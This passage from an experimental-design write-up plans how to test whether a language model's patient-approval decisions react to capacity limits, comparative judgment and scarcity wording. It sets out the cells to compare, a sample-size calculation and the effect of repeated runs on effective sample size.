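Every prompt states that ten patients have applied, and the model has to approve everyone who qualifies unless there are too few places. The three limits, two kinds of judgment and two wordings make 12 combinations, or cells. Suppose the model approves half of the patients when there is no limit. If it maximised total benefit and knew where to set the cut-off, its approval rates would be:

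| Limit | Separate, plain | Separate, scarcity framing | Comparative, plain | Comparative, scarcity framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten places | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three places | About 30% | About 30% | 30% | 30% |

Each comparison between cells isolates a different cause, as long as everything else in the prompt stays the same.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
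|---|---|
| No limit and ten places | The model reacts to a stated limit that excludes nobody |
| Ten places and three places | The model reacts to a real shortage |
| Plain wording and scarcity framing | The model reacts to the language of shortage |
| Separate and comparative judgment, with no limit | Seeing other patients changes its decisions without any shortage |
| Effect of losing seven places in separate and in comparative judgment | The effect of a shortage depends on whether the model can compare patients |

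The approval rate shows how strict the model is, and the order of the scores shows whom it favours. If the order changes more than it does between two runs of the same prompt, that is evidence that the model's criterion has changed. In the comparative cells with three places, the limit fixes the approval rate, so only the order is informative.

A small change in the approval rate takes many cases to detect. Suppose scarcity framing lowers approvals from 50 to 45 per cent when there is no limit. For two separate groups of patients with approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each cell is:

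n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Here:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The 12 cells would therefore need about 18,700 decisions in total. The comparative cells would need somewhat more if decisions about patients in the same pool are correlated. Detecting a 5-point difference between two effects, as in the last comparison in the table, would take about twice as many cases per cell.

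Using the same patients in every cell reduces the number needed, because differences between patients no longer add noise to the comparison. If the framing turned 7 per cent of decisions from yes to no and 2 per cent from no to yes, about 280 patients would be enough. If the figures were 12.5 and 7.5 per cent, it would take about 625.

Running the same case again in the same cell is different, because it adds no new patients. Suppose a researcher runs 156 patients ten times each to get 1,560 answers. If the model always gives a patient the same answer, the extra runs add nothing and the sample is still 156. More generally, with k patients, m runs of each and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same patient, the answers are worth:

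km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.9, the 1,560 answers are worth about 171. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how consistent a model is, but they can't show how it would treat other patients.

Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices, but from only four scenarios, and they warn that their margins of error don't cover new scenarios. After GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o read the cards, almost all of their remaining sensitivity to wording came from the outbreak scenario in which 400 people "will die". Running that scenario more times could not show whether the models react to any mention of death or only to this well-known puzzle.
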